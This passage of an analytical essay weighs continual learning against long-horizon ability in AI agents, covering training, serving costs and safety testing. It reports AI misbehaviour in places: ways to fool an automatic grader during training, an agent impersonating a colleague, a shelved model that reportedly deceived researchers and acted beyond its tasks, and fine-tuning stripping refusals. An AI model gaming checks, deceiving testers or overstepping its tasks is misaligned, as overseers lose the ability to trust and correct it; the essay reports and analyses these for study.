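where π(a_t | s_t) is the probability the model gave to action a_t in situation s_t, and R is the reward compared with the average. R is the same for every step. If a 100-step run fails because of step 18, the update makes the other 99 actions less likely too. Only over many runs do good actions come out ahead.

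The error that causes a long task to fail often happens well before the failure is visible. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced 95 failed runs by teams of agents. They found that the original error typically came 18 percent of the way through the run, and that the failure typically became visible after another two-thirds of the run had passed.

They also describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent its last 81 turns waiting for a reply. A single mark of "failed" does not distinguish between these three mistakes.

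Long episodes are also slow. If an attempt takes an agent six hours, running a thousand copies at once produces more attempts, but the developer still waits six hours for the first complete result. A task that depends on a customer's reply can take days.

### Checks, simulators and teams

The most direct remedy is to reward the agent for completing parts of the task. Suppose a task has ten stages and the agent passes each half the time. It completes the whole task about once in a thousand attempts, but with a check after the first stage, every attempt provides some information. *Pushing the Error Frontier* (2026) describes a related method that finds the point where an agent's own run stops being reliable and concentrates guidance on the steps after it. As the agent improves, that point usually moves later in the task.

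Someone has to write the checks, and AI judges are not yet good at finding mistakes without them. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) tested whether six leading models could identify the first mistake in failed runs. The best found it in 27 percent of software engineering runs and 32 percent of command-line runs. GPT-5.5 came within three steps of it in about half of the software engineering runs, which might be close enough to guide training.

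An agent can also pass all the intermediate checks and still fail. In Wan and colleagues' 20-step chains, 77 percent of failed runs left the web service in the correct state but gave an unacceptable final answer. Nearly all of these runs came from two of the simulated services, so 77 percent is not a reliable estimate for other kinds of work.

Simulated environments make practice easier to provide, because a developer can reset a simulated company, run thousands of copies, and have a program score the results. But the program's scoring can be wrong. Wan and colleagues ran several automatic checks on their tasks, and a reviewer still found six ways to fool the grader. They fixed these, but a model in training makes far more attempts than one reviewer, and training makes it more likely to repeat any trick that raises its reward.

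Teams of agents can divide a long task into short ones and check one another's work. If three agents are each right 99 percent of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 99.97 percent of the time. In one version of Pai and Xian's experiment, copies of the model did the arithmetic and voted on each result, while another copy kept track of the overall calculation. Voting made the arithmetic reliable, and most of the remaining failures came from the copy keeping track. When Sinha and colleagues tested models on running sums, voting helped only a little.

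Adding agents also doesn't ensure that any of them will act on a warning. In 72 percent of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, evidence against the error had appeared before the failure, and in 88 percent of those cases no agent acted on it. Much of the information needed for recovery was therefore already available. The researchers looked only at failures and used Claude to annotate them, so these figures don't measure how often teams of agents catch their mistakes.

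### Does practice in many environments generalise?

Practice in simulators prepares a model for unfamiliar tasks only if the skills carry over, and on long tasks they have to carry over almost completely. Suppose a model gets each step right 99.9 percent of the time in environments like those it trained on and 99 percent of the time elsewhere, and a single wrong step fails the task. The difference is barely noticeable on short tasks, but the task length at which the model succeeds half the time falls from 693 steps to 69.

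Ilya Sutskever doubts that skills carry over this well. In his November 2025 interview with Patel, he compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and learns every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Sutskever expected the second to have the better career, and said current models are more like the first.

In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (September 2026), Patel asked three researchers for the most likely technical reason why superintelligence might not have transformed the world by 2036. Beren Millidge, who worked on the Zyphra study of plasticity, answered that AI might be "extremely good at everything that people put into a benchmark" or a training environment, but held back by a lasting gap between simulation and reality. He thought this unlikely, because reinforcement learning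 already generalises to some extent in practice.

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, agreed that this could be the reason. He added that people keep running into areas where models have worse judgment or cannot check their own work well enough. The second weakness corresponds to a low r in the formula, which would limit long tasks even if p were high. Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at Baseten, said the answer depends on how far today's combination of transformers (the standard design for language models) and reinforcement learning is from the best learner that could run on a chip. Patel had asked all three to explain a disappointing outcome, so their answers are not forecasts.

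Results since Sutskever's interview favour Millidge's view. Models have scored almost perfectly on ARC-AGI-3's hidden games, which is hard to explain if they can do only what they have practised. But those games are short, and developers could train models on similar ones. A better test would be to train a model in many kinds of environment, leave out one kind, and measure how its success there falls as tasks get longer. Google researchers did something similar in 2021 by leaving whole types of dataset out of training, though their tasks were short.

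### When nobody can check the result

All these calculations assume that someone can tell whether a step was right. Suppose the bookkeeper asks an assistant to reorganise the firm's accounts so they still work if the firm doubles in size. The assistant has to decide how finely to divide costs and which records to merge. No program can mark these choices as right or wrong, and a bad one may cause no trouble for a year.

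*The Tasteful Agent* (2026) tested models on choices that affect later work and found that, on average, the models chose less accurately when the consequences appeared later. Going from the lowest to the highest reasoning setting hardly helped, changing GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy by −0.2 points and GPT-5.6 Luna's by +2.2. Both models reasoned longest about the choices they most often got wrong, which suggests that they detected which choices were hard but lacked evidence that only the later work would provide.

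For tasks like these, a developer can ask people to judge the work, or train a second model to imitate their judgments. Either method can reward accounts that look well organised today. But the most useful time to judge the bookkeeper's accounts is after the firm has grown, and by then the developer will probably have replaced the model.

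## Does advanced AI need either ability?

Whether it matters that a developer replaces a model before anyone can judge its work depends on what people want from AI. "Advanced AI" can mean at least three things:

- solving hard, self-contained problems, such as proving a theorem, where the question comes complete and the solver can forget everything afterwards
- doing a whole job for months, as a remote worker does, which includes learning how one employer wants things done
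- acting indefinitely in a changing world, where nobody can list the tasks in advance

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) separates definitions of AGI that require AI to do tasks out of the box from those that require it to learn to do them. OpenAI's charter uses the first kind, asking for "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". François Chollet, who devised the ARC tests, defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Advanced AI therefore needs to learn by Chollet's definition, but we can't infer from this how much a frozen model could accomplish. Whether advanced AI needs to learn is only an interesting question under definitions based on what a system does.

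### Hard, self-contained problems

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof checkers the next day.

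According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge steered Claude's work, starting in an easier setting and then moving to another in which he hoped to combine two ideas. He says Claude made a crucial late suggestion. In August, Anthropic had reported that in an earlier attempt Claude could not resolve the hypothesis when asked, but found a different result along the way.

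Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) reports that OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture on 6 October. The conjecture concerns the limits of approximate answers to optimisation problems. OpenAI also posted hundreds of other mathematical manuscripts that day. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, and solved or made progress on 372 of them, about 9 percent. That success rate would be unacceptable in bookkeeping, but mathematicians can check the proofs and discard the failures.

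A self-contained problem can still take a long time. Anthropic reports that a team of Claude agents, running largely autonomously, wrote a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean in eleven days. People sometimes commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but the only line of Lean they wrote was the statement of the theorem. The theorem already had a human proof, so this is better evidence that the agents can sustain a long task than that they can produce original ideas.

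Lean also makes long tasks easier. It rejects any invalid step, so an error can't go unnoticed and ruin later work, and the growing collection of proved results serves as an external memory free of false theorems. The agents still had to check one another's statements, because a theorem can be true without meaning what its author intended. Few other kinds of work have a tool like this. Williams says models might solve the hardest mathematical problems and still "struggle to plan a wedding or produce a podcast".

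It is not publicly known whether the systems behind the Riemann and Unique Games proofs updated their weights as they worked. Accounts of the Riemann proof describe a mathematician directing Claude and don't mention training during the search, but that doesn't rule it out. The Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old problem in algebra that Alpöge disproved in July 2026, is a clearer case. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* identifies the model used as Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had released that model in June, and released models have frozen weights. Even if one of the other systems adjusted its weights to a single problem, that would be test-time training rather than continual learning.

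So this target requires long-horizon ability, at least where a program can check the work, but probably not continual learning. In May, Lampinen wrote in *What are the real problems of continual learning?* that continual learning is "not obviously a necessary feature for achieving any particular goal". A mathematician might learn a new field more efficiently than a language model, but the model can still discover something in it.

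The word "particular" limits his remark. Developers may be able to train a model to achieve each goal that someone names in advance. It doesn't follow that one fixed model could achieve every goal, including those that nobody has thought of yet, which are common in jobs.

### Whole jobs

Patel's case for continual learning rests on three premises about jobs: much of a job consists of skills and knowledge specific to one workplace, nobody can train all of these into a model beforehand, and the model cannot retain them from one day to the next through written notes.

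In his December 2025 essay, Patel illustrates the first two with a dinner conversation. A biologist said she had been examining slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification was a textbook problem and that they could easily train a model for it. Patel thinks this answer misses why people are useful. The biologist's laboratory prepares slides in its own way, and her next small task will be different. Building a training pipeline for each task would take more work than it saved.

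He is probably right about the pipelines. But a model with good general vision might manage after seeing ten labelled slides in its context window, with no further training. Amodei gave a broader version of this reply in a February 2026 interview with Patel on the Dwarkesh Podcast, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Patel had taken the laboratories' many practice environments as a sign that models can't learn on the job. Amodei answered that the environments are meant to help models generalise, and that Anthropic isn't trying to cover every skill. He compared them to the change from GPT-1, which was trained on a narrow range of fiction and did poorly on other text, to GPT-2, which was trained on a wide range of web pages and began to generalise.

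The argument therefore depends mostly on the third premise, about notes. Patel defends it with a thought experiment about teaching the saxophone. A student makes one attempt and leaves. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student, who has never touched a saxophone, reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker. No student will succeed, however good the notes become. Patel has seen milder versions of this in his own work. Claude Code would sometimes undo a hard-won improvement because it had condensed the session into a summary that left out the reason for the change.

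Mowshowitz (2025), in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, thinks better working methods would fix most of this. A programmer can explain an improvement in a comment next to the code, where the model will read it before changing anything. A model can also read hundreds of thousands of tokens of notes, write its own tools, and restart from exactly the same state as often as necessary, which a human student can't do. Mowshowitz adds that employers spend years training people, but hardly anyone has put comparable effort into preparing an AI system for one job.

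The saxophone example also assumes a beginner. A session musician can play well with an unfamiliar band after reading the score and a page of comments from the bandleader, because the comments only have to adjust a skill the musician already has. Current models are closer to the session musician in writing and programming, and perhaps closer to the beginner in judging which moment of a three-hour interview will make people laugh.

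Nathan Lambert goes further in Interconnects, calling continual learning as Patel describes it "a systems problem rather than a learning problem". He points out that almost nobody has collected everything relevant to their job in a form a model can read. All the writing on Interconnects is about 500,000 tokens by GPT-5 Pro's estimate, small enough to fit in one context window. He expects stronger models with enough context to produce results that look the same as continual learning.

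Patel and Amodei got closest to the real disagreement when they discussed programming. Amodei said that users of Claude Code seldom complain that it hasn't worked at their company for a year. Patel replied that programming is unusual because the code serves as a written memory. Amodei took this as support for his view, because the model reads the code and gets from its context what a new employee might need six months to learn. Both points are sound, so the dispute depends on how much of a job's knowledge is written down, or could be.

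Someone who reads, hears and writes 20,000 words per working day gets through about 2.5 million words in six months, or about 3.3 million tokens. That is more than three times what today's largest common context windows hold, so a record of it all would need condensing to fit, though not drastically. Amodei describes longer contexts as an engineering problem. However, the figure leaves out everything a worker sees besides text, and a model with all the text in its context may still fail to apply it, as some agents did on Continual Learning Bench.

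A whole job therefore needs some kind of lasting learning, but nobody has shown that the model's weights have to change. Patel thinks they do. He wrote in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, from August 2026, that AI cannot do whole jobs as competently as people if it has to "just write Markdown files from session to session". The Remote Labor Index doesn't test this claim, because each of its projects ends when the work is delivered.

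Some of the disagreement is also about different thresholds. Mowshowitz claims that models without continual learning would still transform the economy, and Amodei claims that they could earn trillions of dollars. Either claim could be true even if such models never did a whole job as well as a person. Patel himself guessed that if progress had stopped in June 2025, less than 25 percent of white-collar employment would have disappeared, but a loss near that limit would still be an enormous change.

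### Whether slow learning is the deeper problem

Some critics think that models learn too slowly for on-the-job learning to be worth much, and that this is a bigger problem than storing the lessons. The larger Olmo 3 model was pretrained on 5.5 trillion tokens, or roughly 4.1 trillion words. A person who took in 30,000 words a day for 20 years would encounter about 220 million words, so the model's training data was nearly 19,000 times as large. An assistant that had to be told about the April start a hundred times before learning it would be of little use to the bookkeeper, even if it then remembered it permanently.

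In a reply to Patel that Mowshowitz reprints, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt says he thinks people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting a lot in response. He argues that reinforcement learning could do the same for models, but that they learn less from each example than people do and are less able to judge their own work reliably when training rewards them for judging it favorably. He regards both as differences of degree and expects them to shrink.

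Ilya Sutskever is more doubtful about the current approach. In November 2025 he predicted that scaling models up another hundredfold would make a difference but would not transform what they can do (*Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, 2025). The advances of 2026 don't clearly refute him, because developers publish too little about their training for outsiders to separate the effect of scale from that of better methods.

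Amodei grants that the difference in data between people and models is a puzzle but guesses that it may not matter. People are born with brains shaped by evolution, whereas a model starts from random weights, so he places pretraining somewhere between evolution and human learning. He says that after pretraining, models adapt quickly to what is in their context.

GPT-6 Astra's efficient play in the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 supports him on that last point. The games are small, but the model learned them quickly. Writing a lesson into the weights is still slow and unreliable, as O'Neill and colleagues found with their twenty invented facts. The gap between people and models may now be more in retention than in speed of learning.

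### A world too large for any fixed model

The most general argument for continual learning comes from Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed, who founded the company Oak Lab. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* summarises their "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is massively more complex than any agent or simulator. An agent can therefore only approximate the world and has to keep updating its approximation. Sutton thinks the term "continual learning" is redundant, because "all learning is continual".

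A toy example shows why a small agent benefits from updating. Suppose the right answer alternates between +1 for 30 days and −1 for 30 days. The agent has a single weight, which is also its prediction, and it isn't told which period it is in. The best fixed weight is 0, with an average squared error of 1. An agent that sets its weight to yesterday's right answer is wrong only on the day of a change, when it is off by 2, so its average squared error is 4/30, or about 0.13. Updating helps even though the same cycle keeps repeating, because the agent is too small to represent the whole cycle and does better by following the part it is in.

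A larger agent that could count the days would make no errors once it knew where the cycle began. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) instead makes the agent part of the environment, which constrains it however large it is. This fits AI systems that deal with one another. If a firm and its suppliers all use larger models to negotiate with each other, the world each model has to predict grows too.

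The hypothesis is a convincing argument that an agent acting indefinitely has to update something, but a weaker argument that it has to update its weights. In the toy example, a frozen model with the rule "repeat yesterday's answer" would do exactly as well as the learner, as long as yesterday's answer was in its context. The hypothesis also doesn't specify how often updates have to happen. Multiplication doesn't change, tax rates change about once a year, and a competitor's prices may change every hour.

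It also doesn't require the system to update itself if developers are always available to notice changes and retrain the model. An agent that has to act indefinitely without such help does need to update itself. This is the only one of the three targets for which the claim of necessity seems secure.

### How each ability can replace the other

Adapting to a new task differs from learning on the fly if the learning has to last, though Chollet once told Patel that the two sounded like the same thing and asked how he would distinguish them. Either ability can make up for a lack of the other.

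The better a model's zero-shot ability, the less it has to learn on the job. Suppose a bookkeeping job requires 200 facts and habits specific to the firm. A weak model may need someone to teach it all of them. A stronger one might work out 180 from the ledgers, old emails and a general knowledge of accounting. The 20 it still had to learn would fit on a page of notes.

Learning during a task also lowers the zero-shot ability the task requires. If any error ruins a 700-step task, an agent with a constant error rate can afford about 0.1 percent per step and still succeed half the time. Now suppose the agent learns as it goes, and its error rate halves every 100 steps. If its initial rate is e, the expected number of errors over the whole task is about

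e · 100 / ln 2 · (1 − 2⁻⁷) ≈ 143e.

For a 50 percent chance of success, this has to equal about 0.69, so e can be as high as 0.48 percent. The agent can start with almost five times the error rate and have the same chance of success. None of this learning has to last beyond the task, so in-context learning would be enough.

Training for one ability might produce the other. A reader commenting on Patel's December essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site suggested that a model trained in enough different environments might learn how to learn. The reader proposed testing whether models trained in more environments learn new tasks faster in use, without further training. If they do, that would undermine Patel's reading of the laboratories' behaviour, because the practice environments he sees as a substitute for a humanlike learner would be a way to make one.

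Each ability can only partly substitute for the other. If nobody has written down that the firm's owner hates pie charts, an assistant has to find out and remember, however strong its general ability. Learning on the job helps little when there is only one attempt and an early error is final, as when a firm submits a bid for a contract.

### Replacing the model instead

Developers can also release new models often instead of relying on either ability. This keeps general knowledge fairly current, but with a delay. Claude Fable 5 came out more than four months after its training data ended. If Anthropic released a new model every month with the same delay, its users' models would always be between four and five and a half months out of date. Retrieval can supply newer public facts. To train on private facts, such as those about a firm's financial year, the developer would need the firm's permission.

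The delay could shrink, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, described one way in a reply that Mowshowitz quotes. In the scenario, developers fine-tune the model every week and eventually every day, using more and more data from its own work. Beren Millidge suggested a related arrangement to Patel, in which specialised agents learn on different jobs and a central model periodically absorbs what they have learned. With daily updates, releasing new models would differ from continual learning mostly in who runs the process.

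Kokotajlo also argues that once models are better than any human programmer, they will speed up progress on algorithms, and flexible learning that might otherwise have arrived in 2032 will come much sooner. In that case, even if the most advanced AI does need continual learning, frozen models would help develop it.

In December 2025, Patel called a version of this idea "super implausible". He wrote that people have worked on how to build a general learner for most of a century, and he doubted that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn would find the answer. Mathematical work in 2026 weakens this objection. A model that Patel would not call a humanlike learner helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which people had failed to prove for 167 years.

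But research on learning algorithms has no equivalent of Lean, a proof checker that can verify a theorem without any experiments. Researchers have to test a new training method experimentally, and some failures take a long time to appear. In the Zyphra study of plasticity, the larger models seemed fine for many rounds before they got worse at learning. AI systems doing this research would have to run such experiments too, though they could run many at once. Williams thinks the skills behind the Riemann proof might carry over to making AI models more capable, but concludes that "nobody knows for sure".

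### How the predictions for 2026 turned out

Sholto Douglas made the boldest forecast, that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026, as Transformer reported in January. With less than four weeks of the year left, no one has publicly shown such a solution. In August, Patel was still writing about what would change "by the time continual learning works". A laboratory could have something better that it has not made public. Anthropic, for example, used its Mythos model internally for about four months before releasing it.

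Patel was about right on the substance of his more modest forecast, that laboratories would release something they called continual learning and that it would be real progress. Anthropic's and OpenAI's background processes that organise memories are progress of a kind, but the companies generally present them as memory rather than continual learning. Lambert predicted better context management in 2026 and something that feels like rapid adaptation in 2027, and his 2026 prediction fits well.

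Douglas and his colleague Trenton Bricken predicted in 2025 that reliable computer-use agents would exist by the end of 2026. In Patel's description of their forecast, a user could say "Go do my taxes", and the agent would search emails and orders, chase missing invoices, ask about doubtful expenses and file the return. Scores on OSWorld, a test of computer use, rose from about 15 percent to between 65 and 70 percent in the 15 months before Amodei's interview. However, no model tested on the longer tasks of OSWorld 2.0 completed more than 10 percent of them. Those models date from the spring, and their successors are much better at other long tasks, so the forecast may be too early by only a year or so.

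Patel bet against it and put even odds on 2028. He also predicted that models in 2026 and 2027 would not handle an involved, week-long project on a computer. That prediction now looks too pessimistic for software, where the best models finish about half of the tasks that take a person a working week. It may still hold for work like his tax example, which depends on other people's replies and many different websites.

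Forecasts about self-contained problems erred in the other direction. After an AI system solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September, expert forecasters gave a 10 percent chance that another Millennium Prize Problem would be solved by the end of the year. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, might come in 2050.

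The remaining forecasts can't be judged yet. In February, Amodei said there was a good chance that continual learning would be solved within a year or two. He also had a hunch, at about 50%, that within one to three years AI could match a video editor who had worked for Patel for six months. In 2025, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of flexible online learning by the end of 2028. Patel gave 2032 as his date for an AI that learns any white-collar job as easily as a person does.

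## Why companies prefer models that stay fixed

Even if one of those forecasts comes true, companies will still have to decide whether to sell a model that updates itself. The commercial part of the argument is that companies earn more from models that are reproducible and efficient. Outsiders can't check this directly, because companies don't publish separate profits for fixed and changing models. But they can examine the costs that updating would add, and whether each one rules out self-updating or only makes it more expensive.

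### One copy for many customers

To produce a token, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory, which takes the same time however many users are waiting. Providers therefore process requests in batches. In Patel's interview *Reiner Pope*, from April 2026, the chief executive of the chip company MatX gives a simple estimate of how long each step takes. For a batch of B requests, it is about

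t = max(B · c, m + B · k),

where c is the calculation time per request, m is the time to read the weights, and k is the time to read one user's stored context. Each request gets one token per step, so the cost per token is proportional to t / B.

A model with 70 billion weights at 16 bits (2 bytes) each takes up 140 GB. Pope puts the memory speed of Nvidia's Rubin chips at about 20 terabytes per second, so m, the time to read all the weights, is about 7 milliseconds. A user with a private copy would tie up the hardware for at least that long per token. If 100 users shared a copy, each user's share of the reading time would be only 0.07 milliseconds.

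Batching more requests together keeps cutting the cost of each one until calculation becomes the bottleneck, at about 300 requests for a model that uses all its weights on every token. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their experts for each token. For a model that uses an eighth of them, the threshold is about 2,400 requests. Pope says serving users without batching can be "a thousand times worse" economically.

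Giving each customer a full private copy of the model that learns is therefore far too expensive for an ordinary product. A firm running hundreds of agents on one problem is an exception, because its agents could fill a batch on their own and share the same weight updates.

Adapters remove most of this cost. A rank-16 adapter for a weight table with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns adds only 0.4 percent to its size, and the server can still run the shared weights once for the whole batch and then add each customer's small correction. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) gives the total storage for N customers as

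N · S_a + S_b,

where S_a is the size of an adapter and S_b the size of the shared model. Chen, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *InfiniLoRA*, list a larger, rank-64 adapter for a 70-billion-weight Llama 3 model at 1.05 GB. With a thousand customers, the shared model and all the adapters would take up 1,190 GB, compared with 140,000 GB for a thousand full copies.

Adapters work less well with mixture-of-experts models, because each expert needs its own adapter weights. A rank-64 adapter for one 60 GB Qwen3 model takes up 6.18 GB, so only 16 fit in 100 GB of memory. Chen and colleagues tested an existing system with 256 adapters on a different mixture-of-experts model. When only a small share of the adapters fitted in memory, the slowest 5 percent of requests took hundreds of seconds to return a first token, although the target was a quarter of a second.

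Most of that delay came from waiting for memory to become free. Loading a rank-64 adapter for a model with 7 billion weights takes only about 28 to 45 milliseconds, according to *Predictive-LoRA* (2025). Chen and colleagues moved the adapters to a separate server, which let their system handle about three times as many requests within strict time limits.

Private adapters also prevent servers from sharing some work between customers. If a thousand customers' requests to the same model begin with the same long instructions, a server can process those instructions once and reuse the result. But a widely used serving program keeps these results separate for each adapter by default, according to *Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA* (2025). The paper describes a modified adapter that can reuse the shared model's results.

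Continual training also costs money. Fallah and colleagues ran their 8-billion-parameter model on one graphics processor and continually trained its adapter on another. An assistant that gets a few corrections a day would leave the second processor idle most of the time, so many customers could share it.

These costs come from giving each customer different weights. A single model that learns from all customers and serves them with the same weights can batch requests as efficiently as a frozen one. Cursor's code-suggestion model, which its developers update every couple of hours, works this way. Serving costs therefore make personal learning more expensive, and nearly rule it out if each customer needs a full copy of the model, but they don't prevent shared learning.

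### Versions that customers can rely on

A business that builds a product on a language model writes instructions for the model, checks its answers and adjusts the product's other software to work with it. If the model suddenly changes, those instructions and adjustments could stop working. Providers therefore sell dated versions of their models, such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07" for GPT-5, which customers can keep using after newer versions appear.

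However, customers can't keep a version forever. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model and at least three months for a specialised variant, but sometimes only about two weeks for a preview. It scheduled that version of GPT-5 to shut down on 11 December 2026, 16 months after its date. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. It retired Claude Sonnet 4.5, dated 29 September 2025, on 30 November 2026. Both companies advise customers to test the replacement on their own work before switching.

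Anthropic says it retires models to make room for new ones, and acknowledges that this harms customers who value a particular model and researchers who want to compare models over time. Reproducibility and efficiency, the two qualities that businesses supposedly prefer, conflict here. Keeping every old model available would be best for reproducibility, but both companies retire models after a year or two, partly for efficiency.

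Even while a model version is available, providers don't promise that it will give the same answer to the same prompt, because models pick tokens partly at random. Customers could once reduce this randomness with a setting called temperature, but Anthropic's models since Claude 4.7 reject any value except the default. Providers do offer a model whose general behaviour stays the same for long enough to test and use, and they warn customers before it changes.

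A self-updating model could meet that standard if its provider released the updates as numbered versions and let customers decide when to switch. Customers would then have to test each new version, and a firm that needed two working days for this could do it every quarter but not every day. The need for stable versions therefore slows updates but doesn't rule them out. It also matters less to customers who would rather have a model that improves than one they have tested.

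Frequent model retirements also weaken the case for putting lessons into weights. An adapter works only with the model it was trained on. When OpenAI retires a base model, it also shuts down the versions customers have fine-tuned from it, so a firm that has taught a model its habits must repeat the training on the replacement. If the firm has instead written a note about the April start, it can give that note to the next model.

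OpenAI's decision to close its fine-tuning service is some evidence of what customers want. In May 2026, the company added a notice to its launch announcement, *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024), that it was winding the service down. Existing customers can't start new training jobs after 6 January 2027. In an email to developers quoted in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026), the company described prompting as "now cheaper and faster" and said fewer uses required fine-tuning.

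This suggests that most customers would rather change a model's instructions than its weights. But customers had to run fine-tuning themselves, so its decline is weaker evidence about demand for a model that learns without any work from them. Google still offered managed fine-tuning of Gemini, and Amazon offered it for Claude. Sawers also quotes Laurie Voss of the AI monitoring company Arize, who thinks a small group of companies is doing more training than ever while everyone else has stopped.

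### Loss of certification

Some customers, such as hospitals and carmakers, may also have to repeat security reviews and outside approvals for a new version. *In-Cell Learning* describes this loss of certification as the main drawback of updating and proposes a way to add knowledge without changing the released file.

The method uses the rounding in compressed models. A 4-bit model stores each weight as one of 16 codes, plus a scale that it shares with nearby weights. Suppose the permitted values around one weight are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Any number between 0.25 and 0.35 rounds to 0.3, so the weight in use could be 0.33 while the stored one remains 0.3. The method confines its changes to these gaps, which the paper calls cells. For a table of stored weights Ŵ, the model actually runs with

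W = Ŵ + M ⊙ tanh(s · BAᵀ),

where M holds the distance from each stored weight to the nearer edge of its cell, less a small margin, ⊙ multiplies the tables entry by entry, and s is a fixed number. Training changes only the two thin tables A and B. The tanh function always lies between −1 and 1, so training can't push a weight out of its cell. The update is a separate file, and removing it restores the released model exactly.

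The method taught several published models between 83 and 99 percent of a collection of real facts. The researchers also taught an 8-billion-weight model six tasks in sequence, in two separate runs, replaying material from earlier tasks. At the end of each run, the model retained at least 92.8 percent of what it had first learned on every earlier task. But the amount it learned from a new task fell by about half over the sequence, from 0.761 to 0.376 in one run and from 0.818 to 0.447 in the other.

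Part of the reason is that each update uses up some of the space in the cells. A model can pass every check on its stored codes and still have almost no room left for new knowledge. The researchers restored the space by rounding the weights again, which creates a new file that they call a major version. They call the updates in between minor versions. A major version lowered average scores on general tests by 0.8 points. Learning the facts did more damage, lowering the score on one common-sense test by 13.7 points over the whole sequence.

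The method keeps the approved model available to go back to and lets everyone see what has been added to it. The researchers do not claim that the original approval covers the updated model, which gives different answers that the regulator has not approved.

A customer could get much of this by leaving the original file alone and running an ordinary adapter next to it. The researchers acknowledge this and compare the two approaches. Confining the update to the cells reduced the damage to unrelated text in all 16 runs where training went normally, but that advantage has more to do with forgetting than with certification. The researchers also do not yet have a way to run the updated model as efficiently as the original 4-bit one.

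Certification therefore rules out undeclared changes to an approved model and makes declared changes more expensive. These costs matter little to the bookkeeper's firm, which never asked for its assistant to be certified.

### Tests describe the weights that were tested

Customers who need no outside approval still rely on the developer's own safety tests, which have become harder to pass. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. According to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), the model did not follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers, and acted beyond its assigned tasks.

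OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and expected its successor to be much better at working without human help. So before a release, a company now has to show that a model is capable, stays within its instructions, and is honest with its testers. The case also shows that one version passing its tests is little evidence that the next version will. If GPT-6 Astra had turned into GPT-6.1 Astra through a series of nightly updates, customers would have been using the faulty model before anyone had tested it.

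Even a small update can make a model less safe. In an experiment by Zheng and colleagues, ten training examples were enough to remove Llama-2-7B-Chat's resistance to harmful requests. Transformer reported that the computer scientist Yejin Choi said at Davos in January 2026 that if a model keeps learning after release, earlier safety tests "may not be valid anymore". *Are we in a continual learning overhang?* says that technical research on alignment, which aims to make AI systems behave as intended, also assumes frozen weights.

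The risk grows with the number of updates. If each update has a 0.1 percent chance of introducing a serious fault, a model that updates every night has a 31 percent chance (1 − 0.999³⁶⁵) of at least one in a year. At that rate, a provider with a thousand customers, each with an adapter that updates nightly, should expect about one faulty adapter every night. The provider would need automatic tests that catch nearly all of these faults, but OpenAI's researchers needed more than a quick automatic check to judge GPT-6.1 Astra.

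A narrow model is easier to test. Baseten's *Continual learning and the post monolith AI era* (2026) argues that the cost of continual learning "scales with generality", because a model that processes only insurance claims has few other abilities that an update could damage. This conclusion suits Baseten, which sells the infrastructure for running many specialised models, but the reasoning is sound. The paper also lists what running such models requires, including tracking versions, comparing them on live traffic, and rolling back bad ones.

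Freezing the weights doesn't fully solve the testing problem, because an assistant that saves notes can still behave differently from the model its developer tested. People can at least read the notes and delete the bad ones. The need for testing is the strongest reason for a leading laboratory to avoid continuous, unsupervised updates to its general models. The laboratory can still test each update before releasing it, though the burden of testing depends on how much the model can do and how much harm it could cause.

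### Two cases of learning from users

On 23 March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot meant to learn from its conversations. Users soon got it to post racist and antisemitic messages, and Microsoft took it offline within a day. Peter Lee, who ran Microsoft's research division, apologised and blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a weakness the company had overlooked. He also wrote that XiaoIce, a similar Microsoft chatbot in China, had about 40 million users.

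Some of Tay's worst messages repeated what users had told it to repeat, and Microsoft never fully explained how Tay learned. Tay is therefore poor evidence about updating weights, but it does show what happens when a system learns from strangers and some of them want it to misbehave.

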